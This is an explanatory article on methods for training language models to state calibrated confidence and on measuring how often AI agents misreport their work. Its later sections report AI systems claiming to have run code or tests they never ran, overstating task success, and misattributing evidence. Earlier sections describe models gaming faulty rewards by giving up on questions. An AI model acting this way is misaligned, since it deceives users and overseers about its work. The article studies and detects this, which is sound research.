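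With the answer fixed, p is fixed too, so the model can't switch to a surely wrong answer and scores best by stating p. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also limit the confidence to between 0.001 and 0.999 when they calculate the score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This caps the penalty, but fixing the answer is what prevents the switch to a wrong one. The Brier score is also bounded, and using it alone still led to total collapse when the model could choose its answer.

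Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on TriviaQA lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers, which takes far more computation, gave an ECE of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.821. A small classifier reading the network's activations had a slightly lower ECE than the trained model (0.019), but it generalized less well to new subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the classifier had an ECE of 0.210, compared with 0.115 for the trained model and 0.448 before training. On CommonsenseQA, the ECE stayed near 0.29 after training, while the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

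Other models improved by different amounts. Llama 3.1's ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 still had an ECE of 0.148 after training, down from 0.533.

*Rewarding Doubt* does not make a model better at answering, and it tested the method on models that gave short answers without a chain of thought. Damani and colleagues tried a similar scheme on reasoning by training their RLVR model further with a Brier reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. The model's overall confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues suspect that RLVR is a poor starting point because it makes a model's outputs too uniform. They used a different scoring rule and model from *Rewarding Doubt*, so the result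 does not show that the original method would fail on reasoning tasks.

### Training for a threshold

A model can also express doubt by abstaining, which a reward can score without any stated confidence. TruthRL, which Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, belongs to a family of methods that Damani and colleagues describe as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and an intermediate value for "I don't know". This is the partial credit for abstaining described earlier, with a single threshold for every question, which Damani and colleagues set at 0.5.

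Such a reward gives a model no reason to distinguish an answer it is 60% sure of from one it is 95% sure of. Once the model has learned to abstain on a hard type of problem, it also stops attempting those problems and loses the chance to learn to solve them. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it matched RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA, but its ECE was 0.31. To measure ECE, they told the model never to abstain and to state a confidence instead, which it had not been trained to do. The result is evidence that learning to abstain does not teach numerical confidence, but it shows little about how well such models abstain.

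A fixed threshold also suits only some users. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the Chinese company ByteDance, therefore tried to let the user choose the threshold. They began with the explicit confidence target that Kalai and colleagues propose, putting a random threshold t into each training prompt and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. But the model's refusal rate barely responded to the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty.

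Their second design moves the decision out of the model. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a program withholds the answer if q is below the user's t. To train it, Wu and colleagues average the reward over all the thresholds a user might choose. They first rescale the scheme so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. If all thresholds are equally likely, the program shows the answer for the fraction q of them and abstains for the rest. The average rewards are

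Right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

Wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q²

Since 2q − q² equals 1 − (1 − q)², this is exactly the RLCR reward. The Brier term in RLCR therefore trains the model for a user whose tolerance for errors could be anything from 0 to 1. If the designer expects most users either to want every guess or to tolerate almost no errors, the same averaging produces a capped logarithmic rule.

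The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, 100 very hard competition-style problems. The calibration error here is a smoothed version of the ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.802 |
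| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

The last column supports the headline claim that a small model can surpass much larger ones at handling uncertainty. It is the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the program abstains, averaged over all thresholds. This equals the logarithm of the model's mean confidence in its right answers divided by its mean confidence in its wrong ones. The small model was about 2.2 times as confident when it was right as when it was wrong, and GPT-5 about 1.2 times. But GPT-5 starts from a far better ratio of right to wrong answers, and averaged over the thresholds, it would still give about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, compared with about 1.5 for the small model. GPT-5 was also only prompted for its confidence, while the small model had trained for this on mathematics.

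The skill transferred in part to SimpleQA. The small model answered only 5.8% of those questions correctly, and training on mathematics reduced its smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459. Wu and colleagues call this on a par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is close to Gemini's 0.451, but Grok's error was much lower, at 0.307. At such low accuracy, an error of 0.459 means that the model still stated about 50% confidence on average for answers that were almost always wrong.

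### Marking single claims

A long solution may contain one doubtful step among many sound ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained other versions to divide the final solution into steps and attach a confidence to each. Steps with confidence below the user's threshold are highlighted rather than deleted, because later steps depend on them and the solution would be incoherent without them.

The training data show only whether the final answer is right, so the team had to combine the step confidences into one number to score. Multiplying them can hide overconfidence in individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give a product of about 11%, which may be suitably low for a wrong solution even though no single step looks doubtful. With the minimum, the model can get a low combined number only by giving low confidence to a particular step, ideally the weakest.

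With GPT-5 judging whether each step was correct, the minimum version had an AUROC of 0.788, the product version 0.741 and the untrained model 0.617. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.719, but its smoothed ECE was much lower than the minimum version's (0.130 against 0.258), largely because 89% of its steps were correct, compared with 54% for the minimum version. The small model may rank steps well partly because it detects when a whole solution is doubtful. The team found that confidence in different steps of one solution tends to rise and fall together.

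### Comparing the reward functions

Tan and colleagues give a test for whether a reward gives a model an incentive to answer wrongly. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and p the probability that the answer is right. If honest reports are optimal, the expected reward for an honest report changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). In any sensible rule, f rises with confidence and g falls, so this gap is smallest at zero confidence, and it is enough to check that a right answer there earns at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both earn 0. Doubling the Brier term makes the rule fail, because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0. The logarithmic rule also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

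They then trained small models with each kind of reward. These are the accuracies for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on DeepMath (a set of mathematics problems), HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA with removals, easy | HotpotQA with removals, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
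| RLCR | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and logarithmic rule | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and logarithmic rule at 19% weight | 53.3% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

Accuracy under the two faulty rules fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Damani and colleagues did not see this selective failure when they tested the logarithmic rule on HotpotQA. The last row shows that a small enough weight makes the logarithmic rule harmless in practice, because a wrong answer then brings more reward than a real attempt only when the chance of being right is below about one in 75.

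Some of the models that gave up replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is at least honest. The two faulty rules work somewhat like hidden confidence targets of 50% and 65%, but no user chose those targets. On DeepMath, the models gave up on almost every question, presumably including some they could have answered reliably.

Training never reaches the optimum exactly, so rules that pass the test can still leave different errors. RLCR penalizes overstating confidence by ten points as much as understating it by ten. Tan and colleagues constructed rules that penalize the two unequally. For a stated confidence q, one of these rules gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true chance is 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.039 and stating 70% lowers it by 0.019, so a model that is slightly off does better to understate its confidence. Across three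 small models, stated confidence mostly shifted in the direction with the smaller penalty. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the required format.

Passing the test also did not guarantee good accuracy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rule just described answered only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems correctly, 20 percentage points below correctness-only training, although in theory the model had nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

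## What goes wrong when models are trained to state their confidence?

Even if a reward is highest when a model states its confidence honestly, it can still train the model badly, because the model learns only from the few attempts it samples at each problem. Several studies from 2026 traced failures to this process and tested fixes. Most of them used Qwen3-8B, the open model whose confidence rose above 0.98 under GRPO, and compared their fixes with RLCR, which rewards a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

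### One reward for two jobs

RLCR gives each response a single reward, so the confidence stated at the end affects whether training reinforces the reasoning before it. A correct answer stated with 20% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the group's average reward is higher than that, GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including the correct reasoning.

Ma and colleagues argue that a conflict between accuracy and calibration is unavoidable in an overconfident model. They assume that right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they derive the direction that improves calibration. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and states 90% confidence on its right answers and 80% on its wrong ones. Its average confidence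 is 84%, which is 44 points above its accuracy. If its accuracy rises to 50% and it states the same confidence on right and wrong answers as before, its average confidence rises to 85%, but the gap narrows to 35 points. Calibration can therefore improve while confidence rises, and the case for a conflict rests mainly on experiments.

One fix, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness, and separately rewards the confidence tokens for how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the success rate across a group of attempts at the same question. With equal weights, if two of eight attempts are right, the target is 62.5% for those two and 12.5% for the rest. Including the group's success rate makes the target less noisy, while including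 the attempt's own result rewards the model for telling right attempts from wrong ones.

Averaged over five mathematics tests, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. On three programming tests, DCPO matched the accuracy of GRPO (51.5% against 51.4%) and reduced the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model for programming, so these results don't test transfer from mathematics.

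Fan and colleagues later retrained RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B as baselines for their own method, as did *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy on mathematics and ECE calculated from stated confidence. The test sets differ, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Study | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
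|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |

RLCR reduced accuracy in two of the three studies but not in the third. DCPO was more accurate than RLCR in two studies and better calibrated in two, but the study that introduced DCPO was the only one where it was clearly more accurate and at least as well calibrated.

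DCPO's penalty is also flawed because it uses the absolute distance from the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem 75% of the time and can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. With equal weights, the targets are 87.5% for right attempts and 37.5% for wrong ones. Stating 75% misses the target by an average of 18.75 points, while stating 87.5% misses by an average of 12.5, so the model earns more reward by being overconfident. Squaring the distance would remove this incentive.

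### Numbers that collapse onto a few values

A model samples its stated confidence, such as "0.9", at random, like the rest of its text. Fan and colleagues identify two problems with this. First, the randomness increases the expected Brier score by exactly the variance of the number. A model can avoid that penalty by always stating the same number in the same situation, but the second problem is that stated values cluster much more than this requires. After training with RLCR or DCPO, as after GRPO, the spread was equivalent to fewer than ten equally common numbers, and right and wrong answers shared the same numbers.

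The other problem is slower learning. If a model writes 0.9 and its answer is wrong, it gets a low reward, but that reward doesn't show whether 0.7 would have been better. Training can compare the two only if the model writes 0.7 on another attempt. If the confidence were instead a smooth function of the model's parameters, the training program could calculate which way to move it and by how much.

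CREDO, short for "confidence readout", makes this possible. Fan and colleagues add two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model writes its answer and a short analysis of what might be wrong, then reaches a position where it must produce one of the two. A program reads their probabilities and computes

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence c of 75%. Training directly reduces the squared difference between c and a target like DCPO's, with equal weights on the attempt's result and the group's success rate. When training the answers, CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose results were far from c, such as confident mistakes and unexpected successes.

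The mixed target pulls confidence towards the average for the question. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, but has evidence that one attempt is 90% likely to be right. With groups of eight attempts, the readout that minimizes the training error is 72.5%. Fan and colleagues accept this bias to reduce noise.

They trained models on mathematics or on programming and tested each on both. The table shows accuracy and ECE, averaged over three training runs.

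| Training and test subjects | CREDO | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 75.2%, 0.103 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |
| Programming, tested on programming | 60.0%, 0.064 | 55.3%, 0.075 | 57.6%, 0.153 |
| Mathematics, tested on programming | 50.4%, 0.138 | 50.2%, 0.228 | 50.8%, 0.330 |
| Programming, tested on mathematics | 56.0%, 0.117 | 51.5%, 0.170 | 54.8%, 0.205 |

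The difference in ECE between CREDO and RLCR in the second row is within the variation between runs. In the last two rows, CREDO is still the best calibrated outside the training subject, but it is no more accurate there than plain GRPO. Both subjects have answers that a program can check, and the tests included no factual questions.

The single confidence number a model writes loses information contained in its probabilities. For their baseline models, Fan and colleagues replaced this number with the average of all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised the GRPO model's AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, but its ECE only fell from 0.199 to 0.192. The averaged confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was still too high overall.

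An alternative that takes less compute also came close to CREDO's calibration on mathematics. The researchers trained a model with plain GRPO and attached a small predictor of correctness at the position of the readout. With one run of each method, the alternative had an ECE of 0.106, against 0.094 for CREDO. The gap was larger on programming (0.125 against 0.052), and CREDO gave more accurate answers in both subjects.

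The finer scale is useful for someone who wants to see only answers above a chosen confidence. On mathematics, RLCR's stated values allowed 15 different cut-offs, while CREDO's readout allowed 372. When each model answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right on 96.2%, DCPO on 94.1% and RLCR on 91.0%. But CREDO's confidence value comes from token probabilities and doesn't appear in the model's text, so the developer has to display it.

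### A habit of high confidence

Stated confidence clustered at high values in three models even before reinforcement learning. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of responses, and their confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

A calibration reward has trouble changing this habit because the model seldom tries anything else. If it states value i with probability πᵢ, each update changes the score (logit) that determines πᵢ in proportion to

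πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that value and J is the average reward over all the values the model might state. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% on 99 attempts in a hundred and 40% on the other one. Stating 40% earns a much better reward, but the push towards it is only about 0.003. It would be about 0.076, 25 times as strong, if the model stated the two values equally often. CREDO has a related weakness, since the gradient of its readout also shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 0% or 100%.

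When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their fix, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, they draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. They then train the model on the confidence in all of these responses, but on the reasoning and answer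 only in the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with five reinforcement learning methods, each with and without CalibSFT first. Eight of the 16 tests were in mathematics, and the other eight were mostly factual questions and reading comprehension, including TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. CoCA and C3RL are two other methods that reward calibration.

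| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

Accuracy also rose, by an average of 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 elsewhere. With RLCR on the much smaller Gemma4-E2B, CalibSFT reduced the average ECE on six of the tests from 0.234 to 0.125. These results are good evidence of transfer from mathematics to factual questions. Still, an ECE of 0.17 to 0.19 is a large gap between confidence and accuracy, and discrimination improved only modestly. Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC outside mathematics from 0.657 to 0.612.

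Fan and colleagues argue that the collapse comes from writing confidence as text and that no change of reward can remove it. CalibSFT spreads out the stated values without changing either the text format or the reward, so the model's initial habit must cause part of the problem. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

### Doubt about the working

A reader who sees "60%" under a long solution can't tell which step to check. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence that the working is sound. If a is the confidence in the answer and w the confidence in the working, the rewards are

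Right answer: 1 − (1 − a)² − λ₁(a − w)²

Wrong answer: −a² − λ₂w²

The RLCR reward consists of the first two terms when the answer is right and the first term when it is wrong. The additional terms penalize a mismatch between the two confidence scores when the answer is right, and any confidence in the working when the answer is wrong.

The second number covers all of the working, so it still doesn't show which step is doubtful. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the working is sound. If a faulty argument happens to reach the right answer, the model gets the highest reward by stating 100% for both numbers.

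The added terms also reward understated confidence. If an answer has an even chance of being right and both weights are 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in the answer and 20% in the working. This bias can lower an overconfident model's calibration error without helping it recognize its mistakes. Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six sets of factual and reasoning questions, and the results outside mathematics partly fit this explanation.

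| Model | Accuracy, RLCR and RL-ARC | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0%, 47.3% | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.0%, 51.6% | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.66, 0.69 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 42.1%, 43.3% | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.64, 0.64 |

ECE improved for all three models, but discrimination improved only for Qwen3-8B. Lee and Lee also tested each added term alone on Qwen2.5-7B. The penalty for wrong answers gave an ECE of 0.15, and the term for right answers gave 0.21, slightly worse than RLCR. They also report that RL-ARC improved the match between w and the soundness of the working, as judged by another language model, though they acknowledge that the judge makes errors.

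*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence at several points within the chain of thought. During training, the method cuts the chain at each point and makes the model answer immediately, several times. The share of right answers shows how promising the partial reasoning is. A small network called a probe takes the model's activations at the same point as input and learns to predict that share. The model's reward is 1 or −1 for its final answer, plus a multiple of a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average at the other points. If the forced answers are right 20%, 40%, 80% and 100% of the time at four points, and the probe predicts 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

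A sudden drop in the probe's prediction can show roughly where a solution went wrong. But the probe estimates how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the last step was valid, so its prediction may stay high after an error that the model usually corrects.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics. They report that their method kept nearly all of GRPO's gain in accuracy and had better calibration. Of the methods they compared, it had the best accuracy and calibration on programming (LiveCodeBench) and science (GPQA), and the lowest calibration error on logic questions (LogiQA). However, the comparison with RLCR mixes differences in training and measurement, because they took RLCR's confidence from its text but used a probe to read the confidence of their own model and the GRPO model.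 The source of the confidence score matters a good deal. On MATH-500, RLCR's written confidence had an ECE of 0.065, while a probe on the GRPO model had an ECE of 0.203.

### From numbers to words

Most people who use a chatbot read sentences rather than probabilities. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to assign a confidence level to each sentence, then have a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite the response with suitable hedges. The second model receives candidate phrases for each confidence level and details such as the intended audience, so developers can change the style without repeating the training.

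The team, at Yale and Google Research, aims mainly for what it calls faithful calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. The team estimates internal confidence from agreement among repeated samples. The reward also includes terms for correctness and for calibration against the facts, but the main scores measure only faithfulness.

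Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) adds a test of self-knowledge. After each response, the model estimates what share of its sentences have a confidence that matches the internal measure. If F is the true share and F̂ the estimate, the program computes

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

For responses with above-average faithfulness, it multiplies the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. If three in four sentences match, the multiplier is 2 when the model estimates 75% and still 1.75 when it estimates 25%. Since even a poor estimate nearly doubles the signal, part of the gain may come from the extra weight on faithful responses rather than from better self-knowledge.

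Liu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 questions about obscure facts from the PopQA dataset and tested them on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. Faithfulness is scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF | RLMF, rewritten in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

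With RLMF, both models scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on every dataset, so the gain extended beyond PopQA. Training on mathematical word problems instead gave averages of 0.80 and 0.81. The results depended heavily on the choice of examples. The researchers had selected questions on which the model rated its own faithfulness very high or very low. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 57% with these questions and 23% with randomly chosen ones.

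GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, but Liu and colleagues prompted these models without training them. Their wording was less faithful than that of the small models, but they were far more accurate, at 69% and 78%.

Human raters preferred the rewritten hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in 95–98% of comparisons, judging them on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. These ratings show that the hedges read well, but researchers would have to ask readers for their own estimates to learn whether "most likely" conveys the probability the model had assigned.

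### Open-ended work and larger models

None of these experiments shows that the repairs work on open-ended tasks at frontier scale. The largest models trained in them have about eight billion parameters, and the tests use questions with known answers. Developers may have used similar methods on their leading models without publishing the results.

Extending these methods to long tasks would require more computing power and, in many cases, another way to judge success. DCPO and CREDO use success rates from eight attempts at each problem, and CalibSFT uses 50. That many attempts is practical for a competition problem but requires a great deal of computation for a task that takes an agent several hours. Many such tasks also have no single result to check. Fan and colleagues suggest training CREDO with graded scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of a response. But a legal memo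 rated 0.7 for quality does not have a 70% chance of being right, and its individual claims may range from certain to invented.

RLMF comes closest to what longer work requires, because it gives each sentence its own confidence and measures faithfulness without an answer key. But it measures internal confidence only by agreement among samples. If an agent writes "all tests passed" in all ten samples, the agreement is perfect whether or not the agent ran the tests.

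## How often do models claim work, checks or results that they do not have?

To find out whether an agent ran the tests it mentions, someone has to compare its account with a record of what it did.

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported its tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model had no tools, so it could not run code, but it often claimed that it had. In one conversation, it claimed to have run a program on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. In another, it gave the user a large number and claimed to have confirmed by computer that it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

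These cases show that a reasoning model can claim to have taken an action it never took and then defend that claim. They don't show how often users of OpenAI's released o3 encountered such claims, because that version can run Python and browse the web. Newer studies examine agents that have working tools and leave a log of how they use them.

### Work reports in real coding sessions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Developers seldom follow every action, so they often rely on the agent's work report to decide whether to accept the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the underlying logs, using real conversations between developers and coding agents from the SWE-chat collection. It defines a report as unfaithful if it contains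 a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results.

To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, researchers began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 claims from the logs.

| Category | Share of claims | What the agent reported | What the log showed |
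|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | A merge for a pull request (a proposed code change) was "Done" | The agent had pushed it to a different copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 | The agent had added four, making ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component carried no sound and caused the silence | No check had isolated that component as the cause |
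| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was running in production and healthy | The healthy result belonged to an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The shares cover only false claims that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so errors that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented.

Some of the overstated claims accompanied real work. In the pull-request case, the agent had created the merge and passed 225 tests before it pushed to the wrong place. In 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it promised behavior that the code didn't deliver under some condition. For example, an agent reported that a list would leave out certain saved sessions, and its tests passed, but under one condition the code returned early and never applied the filter. In 56 claims, the agent treated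 an intermediate step as proof of a final result. One agent added calls to set up database tables and told the user the tables would exist, but the setup routine discarded every instruction it received, and the user got the same errors as before.

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could. They removed reports that were out of scope or whose scope they couldn't determine, which left 435. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool logs, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

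With a sample of this size, chance alone could move the figure by four or five percentage points either way. The sample includes only logs that developers chose to publish, and it leaves out companies' private code. It may also lack sessions whose results a developer abandoned, which would make the rate too low. Claims that the authors could not settle would also make it too low, because a report with only unsettled claims is included in the total but not counted as unfaithful. The study gives no breakdown by model, so the rate may not apply to the newest agents.

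The rate for single claims is lower. Yang and colleagues tested an automatic detector, described below, on 2,356 claims that they had been able to classify as faithful or unfaithful. The published scores imply that about 484 of these, or one in five, were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims can account for at most 148 of them, so the 57 reports with three or more must contain at least about 70%.

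### Why a missing test is not enough

Yang and colleagues labeled a claim unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it went further than the records. The lack of a test was not enough on its own. If an agent changes a line of code and reports the change, the edit is sufficient evidence. But if it also says that the page now loads correctly, the missing test matters, because the edit does not establish that result.

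One agent reported that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, and the command succeeded in that folder, but the agent never checked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file. If they had required a separate check for every statement, their rate would have measured how thoroughly agents test their work, and an agent that accurately described an untested change would have counted as unfaithful.

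A passing test doesn't always support the claim either. In another case, an agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have given the result of the mock test and added that startup in the real program was still unchecked.

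### What a false report costs

The researchers traced what happened after the user challenged the agent in 286 cases. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's recorded response and execution time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. The time excludes pauses before the user's next message but includes repairs and unfinished work that the task would have required anyway, so an accurate report would have saved only part of it.

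Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the first challenges, the share was still 31%. The researchers didn't match the two groups of messages for whether the software worked, and broken software can annoy users even if the agent describes it accurately.

### Detecting unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that runs on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. It receives the complete report and the log of the work that preceded it, but not the user's later reaction. Using the four categories as a guide, it picks out claims it can check against the log, compares each with the relevant records, and returns a verdict with the evidence. The baseline is the same model with the same report and log, but with only a one-sentence request to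 find unfaithful claims.

| Method | Unfaithful claims found (recall) | Alarms that were right (precision) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Baseline | 59.7% | 78.8% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for unfaithful and faithful claims. Both methods do well on faithful claims, so macro-F1 understates the gap between them in finding unfaithful ones. The percentages imply that FaithDetector found about 421 of the 484 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline found 289 and raised 78. FaithDetector, but not the baseline, caught an agent claiming to have built a list that loads more items as the user scrolls, when the code loaded them only at the press of a button.

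These scores may be somewhat too high. The evaluation counts only alarms about claims that the annotators had listed, so a false alarm about any other statement in a report does not lower the precision. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. The comparison is between two complete procedures, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the four categories. This kind of detector also needs a log of actions. A mathematical proof has no such log, so readers have to check it in other ways, as the next section describes.

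### Invented calculations

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model claims to have run a computation that never took place. Their benchmark consists of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In one mode, the model writes a Python function, which a test program then runs. In the other, the model works out the answer in prose. The model cannot execute code in either mode, so it has no grounds for claiming that it ran a program and got a certain value.

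A program searched the responses of eight model configurations for claims of a completed run and flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators then excluded hedges, plans and hand calculations, which left ten responses. Two experts reviewed each of these in full and confirmed that all ten were fabricated. Eight came from two versions of ClimateGPT, a model adapted to climate science, and two came from Qwen-3.6-27B. None came from frontier models.

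If every problem was run three times in both modes, the eight configurations produced roughly 21,000 responses, and the ten confirmed cases amount to about one in 2,000. But the search matched only certain wordings and did not cover chains of thought. Ran and colleagues therefore present the cases as proof that the behavior occurs, not as an estimate of how often. The setting also differs from a coding session, where an agent has more actions to describe and so more chances to describe them wrongly.

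Frontier models sometimes misreported their method. One problem, about the spread of pollution on an overcast night, required the model to use Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 claimed to have used them, but its code contained Briggs's coefficients instead. The researchers could see the substitution because they had the code. If they had graded only the final number, they would have recorded a wrong answer and missed the false claim.

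### Claims that a task is complete

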